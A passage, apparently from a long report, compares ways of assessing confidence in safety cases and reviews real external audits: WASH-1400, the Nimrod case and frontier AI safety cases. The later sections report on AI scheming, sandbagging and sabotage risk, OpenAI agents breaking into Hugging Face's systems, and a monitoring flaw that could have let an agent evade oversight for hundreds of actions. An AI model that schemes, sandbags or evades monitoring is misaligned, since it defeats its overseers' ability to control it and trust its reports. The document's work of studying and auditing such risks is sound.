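Diemert and colleagues compare their findings with five earlier studies, each of 9 to 52 practitioners, that also used interviews or questionnaires. Such studies can show why people avoid a method, but not how many flaws they would find with it. Neither Diemert and colleagues nor Greenwell and colleagues gave reviewers the same argument with and without probabilities, so neither study shows whether a probabilistic model helps a reviewer pass Rushby's test.

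### How much work the numbers take

Thirteen of the 19 participants named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate this work for three methods by counting the decisions an assessor has to make:

decisions = claims × decisions per claim + items of evidence × decisions per item

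The first method is a Bayesian network that uses the noisy-AND and noisy-OR formulas. For a claim with n subclaims, the assessor makes n + 2 decisions, choosing one of the two formulas, a strength for each subclaim and a figure for any remaining doubt. The assessor also gives one figure for each item of evidence. The second method uses Dempster-Shafer theory and requires 2n + 3 decisions per claim. For each item of evidence, the assessor states how acceptable it is and how sure they are of that judgement.

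The third method is Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves. It replaces probabilities with nine named levels of belief, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set, a region of the belief scale with gradual edges. The assessor gives each item of evidence a level and, for each claim, writes a short expression that combines the levels below it. In the cyberattack example, the expression for T could be "the minimum of A, B and C". If A and B are "certain" and C is "uncertain", T is "uncertain". The assessor can also use something close to an average, or write separate conditions for particular combinations.

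Words such as "uncertain" may be easier to choose than a number such as 0.55, and a reviewer can read the expressions directly. But taking the minimum does not add up the doubts. Applied to probabilities, it would give T a confidence of 0.8, the upper Fréchet bound for "A and B and C", which is correct only if the doubts overlap completely. Taking the average can hide a weak claim, as it does in numerical methods.

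Diemert and Weber based the size of a representative argument on six published cases. It has 226 claims and 132 items of evidence.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

In the worst case for Certus, the assessor writes a separate condition for every combination of levels, which is 81 conditions for a claim with two subclaims and 729 for one with three. The average case assumes that only one claim in five needs individual treatment and that software supplies defaults for most of the other settings. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the size of the argument. For an argument with 615 claims and items of evidence, the estimates are 24 hours for the Bayesian network, 45 for Dempster-Shafer and 23 for Certus.

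The hour estimates assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. Diemert and Weber say both figures come from intuition. Grading the evidence therefore takes 11 of the Bayesian network's 14 hours. Dempster-Shafer looks slow mainly because it needs two five-minute judgements per item. If an assessor could make both in five minutes, its total would fall from 26 hours to about 15. The published worst case for Certus is 270 hours, but the stated times give only about 94.

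An outside reviewer usually can't judge a test report in five minutes. At an hour per item, reviewing the evidence would take 132 hours, and the decisions about how claims combine would add two to four hours, depending on the method. On these figures, avoiding probabilities would save a careful reviewer little time.

The defaults that save time can also change the result. For the Bayesian network, Diemert and Weber suppose that software divides the strength evenly among the subclaims, giving A, B and C one third each. With no other doubt, the noisy-AND formula then gives T a confidence of 0.86 instead of 0.612. Even if C were certainly false, T would still get 0.61. A reviewer of such a model should check which settings a person chose and which the software filled in.

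### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read a safety case much faster than people can. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published GSN cases, including one for a drug infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving car. None of the cases had more than 76 elements. The models received each diagram as structured text and reviewed it against four criteria from the GSN standard:

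- whether a reader can follow the argument
- whether its structure is correct
- whether it is complete and clear
- whether it withstands criticism

Yu and colleagues tried three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. Each review scored the case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed). The models' average scores look similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models rarely agreed on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their twelve values range from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine are below zero. Kappa counts scores of 2 and 3 as a full disagreement, so it may exaggerate the differences.

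One of the researchers then rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Step-by-step instructions helped all four models. With these and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average, 1.95. Usefulness ratings were worse. When the models had to criticise the argument, the closest of the four tasks to Rushby's test, their usefulness ratings averaged between 2.7 and 3.55 even with step-by-step instructions.

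These ratings show how good a review seemed to one person. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share of the flaws the models found or compare it with a human reviewer's share.

Some flaws were easy to verify. For example, the infusion pump case uses the label G3 for two goals. The first, that the design prevents the pump from delivering too much of the drug, has no support. The second, which concerns delivering too little, has subclaims and evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first goal lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. All four models sometimes overlooked repeated labels or unfinished goals, although they usually found at least half of the repeated labels.

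An ordinary program can find every repeated label and every unsupported goal, and it will give the same result each time. A reviewer would do better to use such a program for those checks and a language model to suggest objections for a person to assess. The models also reported problems with supporting documents they had not received. An outside human reviewer without access to those documents could not assess them either.

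The four models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The older models' mistakes are therefore weak evidence about how well current models would review a safety case. Anyone with access to a current model could plant flaws in a sound case and count how many the model finds, which would be more informative than another set of ratings.

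Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, use graph neural networks, which learn from both the text of each element and the links between elements. They collected 46 cases written by people and 217 generated by language models. One test was to distinguish real links between elements from pairs that the case's author had not linked. The best network ranked a real link above a false one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three small language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, scored between 51% and 59%. Training the best network only on machine-written cases lowered its score to 67%.

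In a second test, the software had to identify which cases a language model had written. The best networks were right about 97% of the time. But 61 of the 72 test cases were machine-written, so always answering "machine" would have been right 85% of the time. Most of the human-written cases also came from a single drone project and had a different format from the rest, and the networks may have learned to recognise that format. Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using such a result only to select cases for closer human inspection, and say that their method does not assess the quality of an argument.

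The first test resembles Rushby's, since a false link is a kind of planted flaw. But the false links were a random sample of unlinked pairs, many of which would be barely related. In the air traffic case, the faulty step linked the claim that someone had specified the training to the claim that the training's design was valid. Both claims are about training, so software that has learned which elements authors usually link might well accept the step.

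## Independent reviews in nuclear power and military aviation

None of these studies gave reviewers a full-scale probabilistic argument with a public decision depending on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did so in 1977, when it appointed seven people to examine its own *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. According to an NRC history, the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and the government official Saul Levine had led the study, which took three years and cost $3 million. It estimated how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Logical rules linked its claims, and most of the claims had probabilities, though the study was not a safety case because it was meant to estimate risk, not to argue that a plant was safe enough.

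The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study and people who had taken no part in the dispute. They had a year, the cooperation of the NRC's staff and testimony from industry and critics. One member became deputy director of the NRC's research office a month before they finished, so the group was not fully independent. Their findings are in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

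### How WASH-1400 reached its numbers

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes, using "and" and "or" gates to show how they combine. For example, if water can flow through either of two valves, both must stick shut to block it, so an "and" gate joins the two failures.

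In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. Cooling needs only one of its two pumps, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, cooling fails one time in 10,000 and the core melts by this route once in 10 million reactor-years. If one in ten pump failures is caused by a shared power failure that stops both, cooling fails about one time in 1,000 and the core melts by this route about once in a million reactor-years.

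No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt in several hundred reactor-years of operation, so the team could not measure the frequency of core melts directly. It found failure rates for many components, some from outside the nuclear industry, and used expert judgement for much of the rest. The trees for a real plant may contain billions of routes, and the team analysed only those it thought significant.

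Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound. They also accepted subjective probabilities for single steps, provided these were labelled as subjective. They compared such probabilities to horse-racing odds, which are only people's opinions but agree remarkably well with the results over many races. They were more worried about events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

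### The calculation that critics could refute

The most heated argument was about control rods, which operators insert to shut a reactor down. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail, and had data suggesting that a single rod fails one time in 10,000. The probability that all three fail depends almost entirely on what one assumes about causes that could make several rods fail together.

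| Assumption | Probability that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| The rods fail independently | 10⁻¹² |
| WASH-1400's compromise | 10⁻⁹ |
| Plain average of the first and last rows | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One rod failure in 100 takes all three rods with it | 10⁻⁶ |

The team treated the first row as a lower limit and the last as an upper limit, then took the square root of their product. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurdly low, and there was no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. A plain average of the same limits is 500 times higher than the team's estimate. Without any assumption about dependence, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 10⁻⁴. The group recommended that, where data are this scarce, analysts report limits and carry them through the rest of the calculation instead of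 choosing a single number.

This formula mattered no more to the final result than many other parts of the study. In the group's view, it attracted so much criticism because it was mathematically well defined. Critics could prove that it was wrong, whereas on more subjective questions each side could only say that the other was wrong. This is good evidence that a written model can help outsiders prove an error, although part of the NRC's staff went on defending the calculation for years.

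The group also reported a check against operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found a reactor's shutdown system inoperable once, during a test. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would fail about 6 out of every 100,000 times it was needed. This is four to five times WASH-1400's estimate. The estimate for the whole system therefore looks too low, but by much less than a factor of 500.

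### Errors inside the report and errors about the plant

Anyone with the report and a calculator could find some mistakes. When critics asked about contaminated groundwater, the team replied that strontium-90 in a river flowing at 13,000 cubic feet per second would stay well below the permitted concentration. But one of the report's graphs showed more than 100 curies a day entering the water. A river of that size carries about 32 billion litres a day, so the concentration would be roughly 3 billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the drinking-water limit of the time. In its earthquake analysis, the team had left out a factor for the number of pairs of safety systems that could fail together.

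Reviewers could find other mistakes only if they knew how the equipment worked. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled seven of a reactor's eleven relief valves early on and the other four after five and a half hours. Losing those four earlier would have been more dangerous, because the reactor was boiling off its coolant faster then. WASH-1400 put the probability of an earlier failure at 63%, using a standard formula for random failures with an average time to failure of five and a half hours. But the valves worked by compressed air and had stopped because repeated use had emptied the tank. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next. The arithmetic in WASH-1400 was correct, so a reviewer who checked nothing else would have approved the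 estimate.

The team had also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of 4. The group found that the cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, where one component with a known failure rate determines the result. The chart was therefore little evidence that fault trees could accurately predict failure rates for a whole reactor.

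### Error bounds and legibility

WASH-1400 gave its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. Lewis and colleagues were certain that this range was too narrow, but could not say by how much. Some of the study's assumptions exaggerated the risk, such as giving operators little credit for improvising, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Others, such as the treatment of shared causes of failure, probably understated it, so the reviewers could not tell whether the probability itself was too high or too low.

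Much of the uncertainty was missing because the team had not accounted for doubts about its own assumptions. It studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range, although many of those lacked a pump control that cut one accident probability by a factor of ten. It also assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to the normal rate. If radiation instead multiplies that rate, the estimated number of cancers rises by a factor of 1.5 to 4.

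Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, dissented on a larger point. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system this complex and be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had shown. His colleagues were divided, and some had what they called a "nagging uncertainty" about accident sequences nobody had thought of. These doubts arose even though the nuclear industry's designs changed slowly and it had failure records for pumps and valves. AI developers usually have neither advantage, so a narrow error bound from one of them deserves more suspicion.

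The report was also very hard to follow. It was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index, and about thirty pages on common cause failures appeared twice with no note that they were duplicates. It did not always indicate whether a number was a measurement, a model's result or an opinion. It also gave medians for skewed distributions whose means were higher, and some readers mistook the medians for means and so thought the predicted failure rates were lower than they were. The group had no reason to trust the parts it couldn't follow, though it did not conclude that they were wrong. Reviewers can't audit an argument, even one set out in trees and probabilities, if they can't trace its figures to their sources.

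Few outsiders were able to attempt a review, because most people with the necessary expertise worked for the reactor industry and the time between the draft and the final version was short. One company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 remained in the final report, though by its own breakdown the team had dealt adequately with 18, which would leave 27. Even the review group had no specialist in human error, so it relied on the opinions of others on that subject.

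### The regulator's response

In 1975, the NRC's press release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, told Congress that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same statement, the NRC still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

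Under their instructions, the staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to send the group's review with every new copy of the study and find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study's estimates. An earlier review would have been more useful, because by then the figures had been in public use for more than three years. The NRC's *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report* records that the NRC appointed a special committee of national and international experts in 1989 to review the study's successor.

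### Separate teams and the same plant

Reviewers usually check a developer's model instead of building their own, so they do not find out whether another competent team would have built a different one. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy began to test this by giving several teams the same problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) describes four such exercises, which covered system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and whole accident sequences.

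The second exercise used a real system, the auxiliary feedwater supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Ten teams had to identify, model and quantify the failures that depended on each other, and the organisers compared their results (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). The human reliability exercise had fifteen teams from eleven countries, including teams from industry, electricity companies and licensing bodies (Poucet, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability in the human factors reliability benchmark exercise*, 1988).

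Because the teams analysed the same plant, differences between their answers must come from their choices about which failures to include, how to represent dependence, and what data to use. Comparing the analyses stage by stage can separate these sources. Two teams may disagree about how the plant works and so draw different fault trees, or they may draw the same tree with different failure rates and need better data. The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainty and eventually agree on common procedures, which suggests that drawing a fault tree was not enough to make analysts agree.

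In the dispute over WASH-1400, the written calculations let reviewers find the assumptions that caused two differences in results, but choosing the right assumption took further evidence. In the first case, four assumptions about the same three control rods produced answers up to a million times apart. In the second, Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk, while Hsieh and Okrent, who allowed for errors in a plant's design and construction, calculated that the contribution might be significant. Lewis and colleagues thought that nobody had yet done the work needed to settle the earthquake question.

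Close agreement between teams would be only partly reassuring, because teams that take a failure rate from the same handbook will all repeat any error in it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot surface in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not enter and that had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A recent safety case for the Nimrod was supposed to find this type of hazard.

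Three organisations had worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in October 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. He found that it was "riddled with errors" and missed the main dangers, as quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on *The Nimrod Review*. He held BAE Systems substantially responsible for these failings, and QinetiQ partly responsible.

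Bruxelles2 (2009) reports his finding that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how extensive the danger was, and made only vague recommendations. Before anyone accepted such work, the ministry receiving it or an independent adviser could have asked which hazards were still unresolved and who would deal with them. These questions need no special notation. In a GSN diagram of the argument, an unresolved hazard would have appeared as a goal without support, but someone would still have had to look at the diagram and refuse to approve it.

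Haddon-Cave attributed the lack of scrutiny to an assumption among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became paperwork to complete. A reviewer could have asked for this belief to be stated as a separate claim with its own evidence, as with the developer's 0.95 in the cyberattack example. That evidence would have been the flying record, and the reviewer could then have asked whether 30 years without this accident ruled out a rare fire in an ageing aircraft.

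A duct rupture in another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 was evidence against the claim. Work on the safety case was still under way, and Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". In Assurance 2.0 terms, it was a defeater. This evidence came from operating the aircraft, so checking the argument's internal logic would not have produced it.

As Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises Haddon-Cave's proposals, safety cases should become "risk cases" that are succinct, easy to understand, light on documents and preferably written by the organisation that has to use them. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement from December 2009. A shorter document would have been easier to read, but QinetiQ's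 part in the failure shows that appointing an independent reviewer does not ensure a proper review of the argument.

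## Outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases and the access they had

Unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, outside reviewers of frontier AI safety cases have usually looked for errors, but the developers decided how much they could see.

One of the most detailed public reviews is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six people applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the intended top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents.

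### An argument that Gemini could not scheme

An AI model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way, and the argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a model with such goals would need both the stealth of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
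- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument clearly, publishing the tests and listing some of its own defeaters. Outsiders can therefore rerun the tests and write down the argument's rules, but they can't recalculate the company's confidence because the company gave no probabilities. The closest it came was the phrase "almost certainly incapable" in the paper's summary, and the diagram of the argument uses the stronger "could not".

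As an invented example, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that Gemini lacks the stealth and 70% confident that it lacks the awareness. Google DeepMind's argument needs only one of these inabilities, so it supports at least 80% confidence in the conclusion, or 94% if the two doubts are independent. The reviewers object that a model with only one of the abilities could still cause severe harm. For example, a model with poor situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. They want the company to argue that Gemini lacks *both* abilities. With the same figures, that argument supports only 50% confidence, or 56% if the doubts are independent.

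The reviewers also describe accidents in which employees give a model far more access than it needs, so that it could do severe damage without either ability. Anyone who takes such accidents seriously has to doubt the rule that a model lacking both abilities is safe. If confidence in that rule is 80%, the guaranteed minimum falls from 50% to 30%. The reviewers did not calculate this, but an outsider can do so from the published argument.

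### From first reading to counter-cases

After background reading on safety cases, each reviewer read Google DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the scope and logic of the argument, wrote its own description of the system, and worked out how that system might cause harm. Some members weighed the evidence while others searched for counterexamples to the premises. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

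Many of the later findings were already on the team's pooled lists from the first reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety work had found more. When the team went back to the lists at the end, it found points that the structured work had not developed, such as the possibility that a model is partly able to scheme. The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with revealing important concerns, but they had no second team for comparison that spent three months reading the paper carefully without the method. Bloomfield also helped to develop the method, so the review is not an independent test of it.

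### What the top-level claim covers

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it describes severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to decide the threshold. The reviewers replied that a developer must still specify the scale of harm its safety case covers. To continue, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

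It was also unclear which system was being assessed. Google DeepMind tested the AI model mostly by itself, but employees would use it with other software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The reviewers divided such a system into eleven components, including the people who assign its tasks and those who can stop it. The company's tests cover only the language model at the centre. A model that seems unaware of its circumstances in a short test might learn more about them over many sessions if the surrounding software saves information from one session to the next.

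The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google-wide use would bring the model much closer to services such as Search and Android, on which billions of people depend. The company expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. During that time, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context. These abilities make a product more useful, but the argument depends partly on the model lacking them.

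After Google DeepMind clarified its top-level claim, the reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate. The company assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The argument therefore depends on safeguards as well as the model's inability, and a reader needs to know what those safeguards are.

It was also unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to make a decision. The official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the company's safety framework calls its approach to this type of risk exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision. If the paper was only research, its lack of a hazard list and numerical risk targets is less troubling, but the objections to its logic still apply. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind.

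### A premise about human employees

Google DeepMind argues that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. In its diagram, the evidence for the premise about humans is "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph to the effect that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

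They offered two counterexamples in which large losses did not require unusual stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more of losses in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million.

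Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it does not count. CrowdStrike's loss does count, and it refutes the premise as written. But both were accidents, and Google DeepMind could restrict the premise to deliberate harm. The CrowdStrike case would then be weaker evidence, though still relevant, because a scheming model might cause damage with a change that looks like an honest mistake.

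Even if the premise about employees is true, the argument also requires that people oversee AI models at least as closely as employees, and that the two are similar enough for the comparison to work. Google DeepMind had itself noted that an AI model may act faster than people can follow, and that economic pressure may weaken oversight.

The reviewers' published list contains 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, and Google DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. The company considered its defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future despite them. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers were therefore partly insisting on answers to doubts the company had already published. They also added new defeaters, including the one that most affects the safety case's logic, which is that a model might need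 only one of the two abilities.

### Moderate evidence about tests, weak evidence about deployment

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the question behind Good's measure. They answered in words, on a scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
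|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Of the five stealth tests, the two that involved covering up an action and avoiding a monitor were the most informative, because a model could fail the others for reasons unrelated to stealth, such as poor planning. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice the same kind of obstacle, a setting that prevented it from finishing its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

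This difference would matter a great deal in a calculation. Suppose an assessor starts with 50% confidence that Gemini lacks situational awareness, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely if Gemini lacks it as if Gemini has it. Eleven independent failures would raise this confidence to about 99%, but three would raise it only to about 77%.

The reviewers considered giving numerical likelihoods but decided against it because the numbers would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The two members who did this part of the work found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that its results were not directly useful. The reviewers left the numbers out even though Bloomfield had published new formulas for calculating confidence only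 four months earlier.

The reviewers never assessed overall confidence, because the argument had not passed the checks of logic and defeaters that Assurance 2.0 requires first. They recommended that developers state their confidence in the top-level claim, or at least identify the parts of the argument they consider weakest.

An assessor can enter a wide range instead of a single figure, so subjectivity alone is not a good reason to avoid numbers. But if the range for "the results carry over to deployment" ran from 0.2 to 0.9, a board would learn little more from the calculation than from the word "weak". The reviewers' verbal ratings are not quite consistent. In one place they treat two of the stealth tests as nearly uninformative, and in a counter-case they count the same two as weak evidence *against* Google DeepMind's claim.

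One of the reviewers' objections is that there is no proof that Gemini did not deliberately underperform on the tests (sandbagging). This is a very high standard, because no behavioural test is likely to provide such a proof. A reviewer could more reasonably ask what the company did to bring out the model's full ability, and the reviewers found no such measures in the paper.

The review might have been much shorter if the reviewers had had closer contact with Google DeepMind. They say they could have rejected the case early because of the missing definitions, and asked for the company's own hazard analysis before spending more time on it. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months writing substitutes for documents that the company may already have had.

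### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic. These reports are mainly prose, but METR had much better access than the Google DeepMind reviewers.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* concluded that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low" but not negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

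For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. A reviewer with both versions can tell readers whether the redacted passages weaken the argument. But METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it did not think its methods would withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

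The next sabotage report, from February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the original version and then a revised draft from March. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it five passages that the public could not see and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could also use its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need.

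METR (2026) reviewed the original version and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the subclaims weak. Its confidence was based partly on people having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is weaker evidence about sabotage nobody would notice than about conspicuous sabotage, and a few weeks without failure do not by themselves support much confidence about the following year.

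A reader can't tell how much each of these considerations contributed to METR's conclusion. If METR had written the subclaims and the deployment record as a model with probabilities, a reader who gave that record less weight could have recalculated the conclusion. Without that model, a reader who disagrees about the subclaims has to guess whether the conclusion would still hold.

In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR questioned evidence from a survey because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the overall argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. An informed reader could probably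 have made both objections from the text of the argument, without any secret material.

That review applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR notes that it does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

METR also piloted a broader arrangement with four developers, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

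The Google DeepMind reviewers had almost no inside information, but they had a structured argument and could attach each objection to the exact claim it affected. METR had inside information and could ask Anthropic what happened in practice, though the reports it had were mostly prose. Each could find faults that the other would have missed. In the published reviews described here, no developer has yet given outside reviewers both the evidence and a model with probabilities that others can rerun.

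### Whether the decision-maker understands the argument

A good review is of little use if the board that receives it cannot follow the argument. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed assessing the board's understanding separately, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that this is no longer a safe assumption because developers work under time pressure and AI can now produce documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them.

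Under their proposal, the decision-maker writes a short assurance case about their own understanding. Its top-level claim is that they understand enough to make this particular decision. It covers four subjects:

- the decision itself
- the reasons for framing the decision in this way
- the system and its surroundings
- the argument that the system is safe

For each subject, the person must show they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. A second document records why the understanding is good enough, for example by identifying the argument's simplifications and explaining why they are close enough to the truth.

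In the cyberattack example, an assessor could ask a director how the supported confidence in T would change if confidence in C, the claim that the test results carry over to deployment, fell from 0.8 to 0.5. With no assumption about dependence, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.55 to 0.25. A director who had read only a summary would probably not know this. A written model makes such questions easier to set and mark, although a correct answer would not show that the director understood the evidence behind C.

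Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products. Working through the example led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone, so we don't know whether the tests can distinguish understanding from good preparation. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model it is buying, which it could include in its own safety case, but frontier developers do not supply one.

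### Short visits to OpenAI

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams used their own methods to test abilities such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work, and drew their own conclusions about them. Such tests can provide evidence for a safety case, but they are different from reviewing its argument.

Outsiders got a closer look in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits. Even with this access, the three could not read all the records, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly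 worse than that of human researchers.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort on computers that could not leave the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

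OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what it had removed. Both organizations expect more transparency in future reviews. Outsiders learned that the monitoring had serious flaws, which is valuable, but they did not learn enough to judge how much those flaws should lower their confidence in a safety case that relied on it.

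### The four agreements of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

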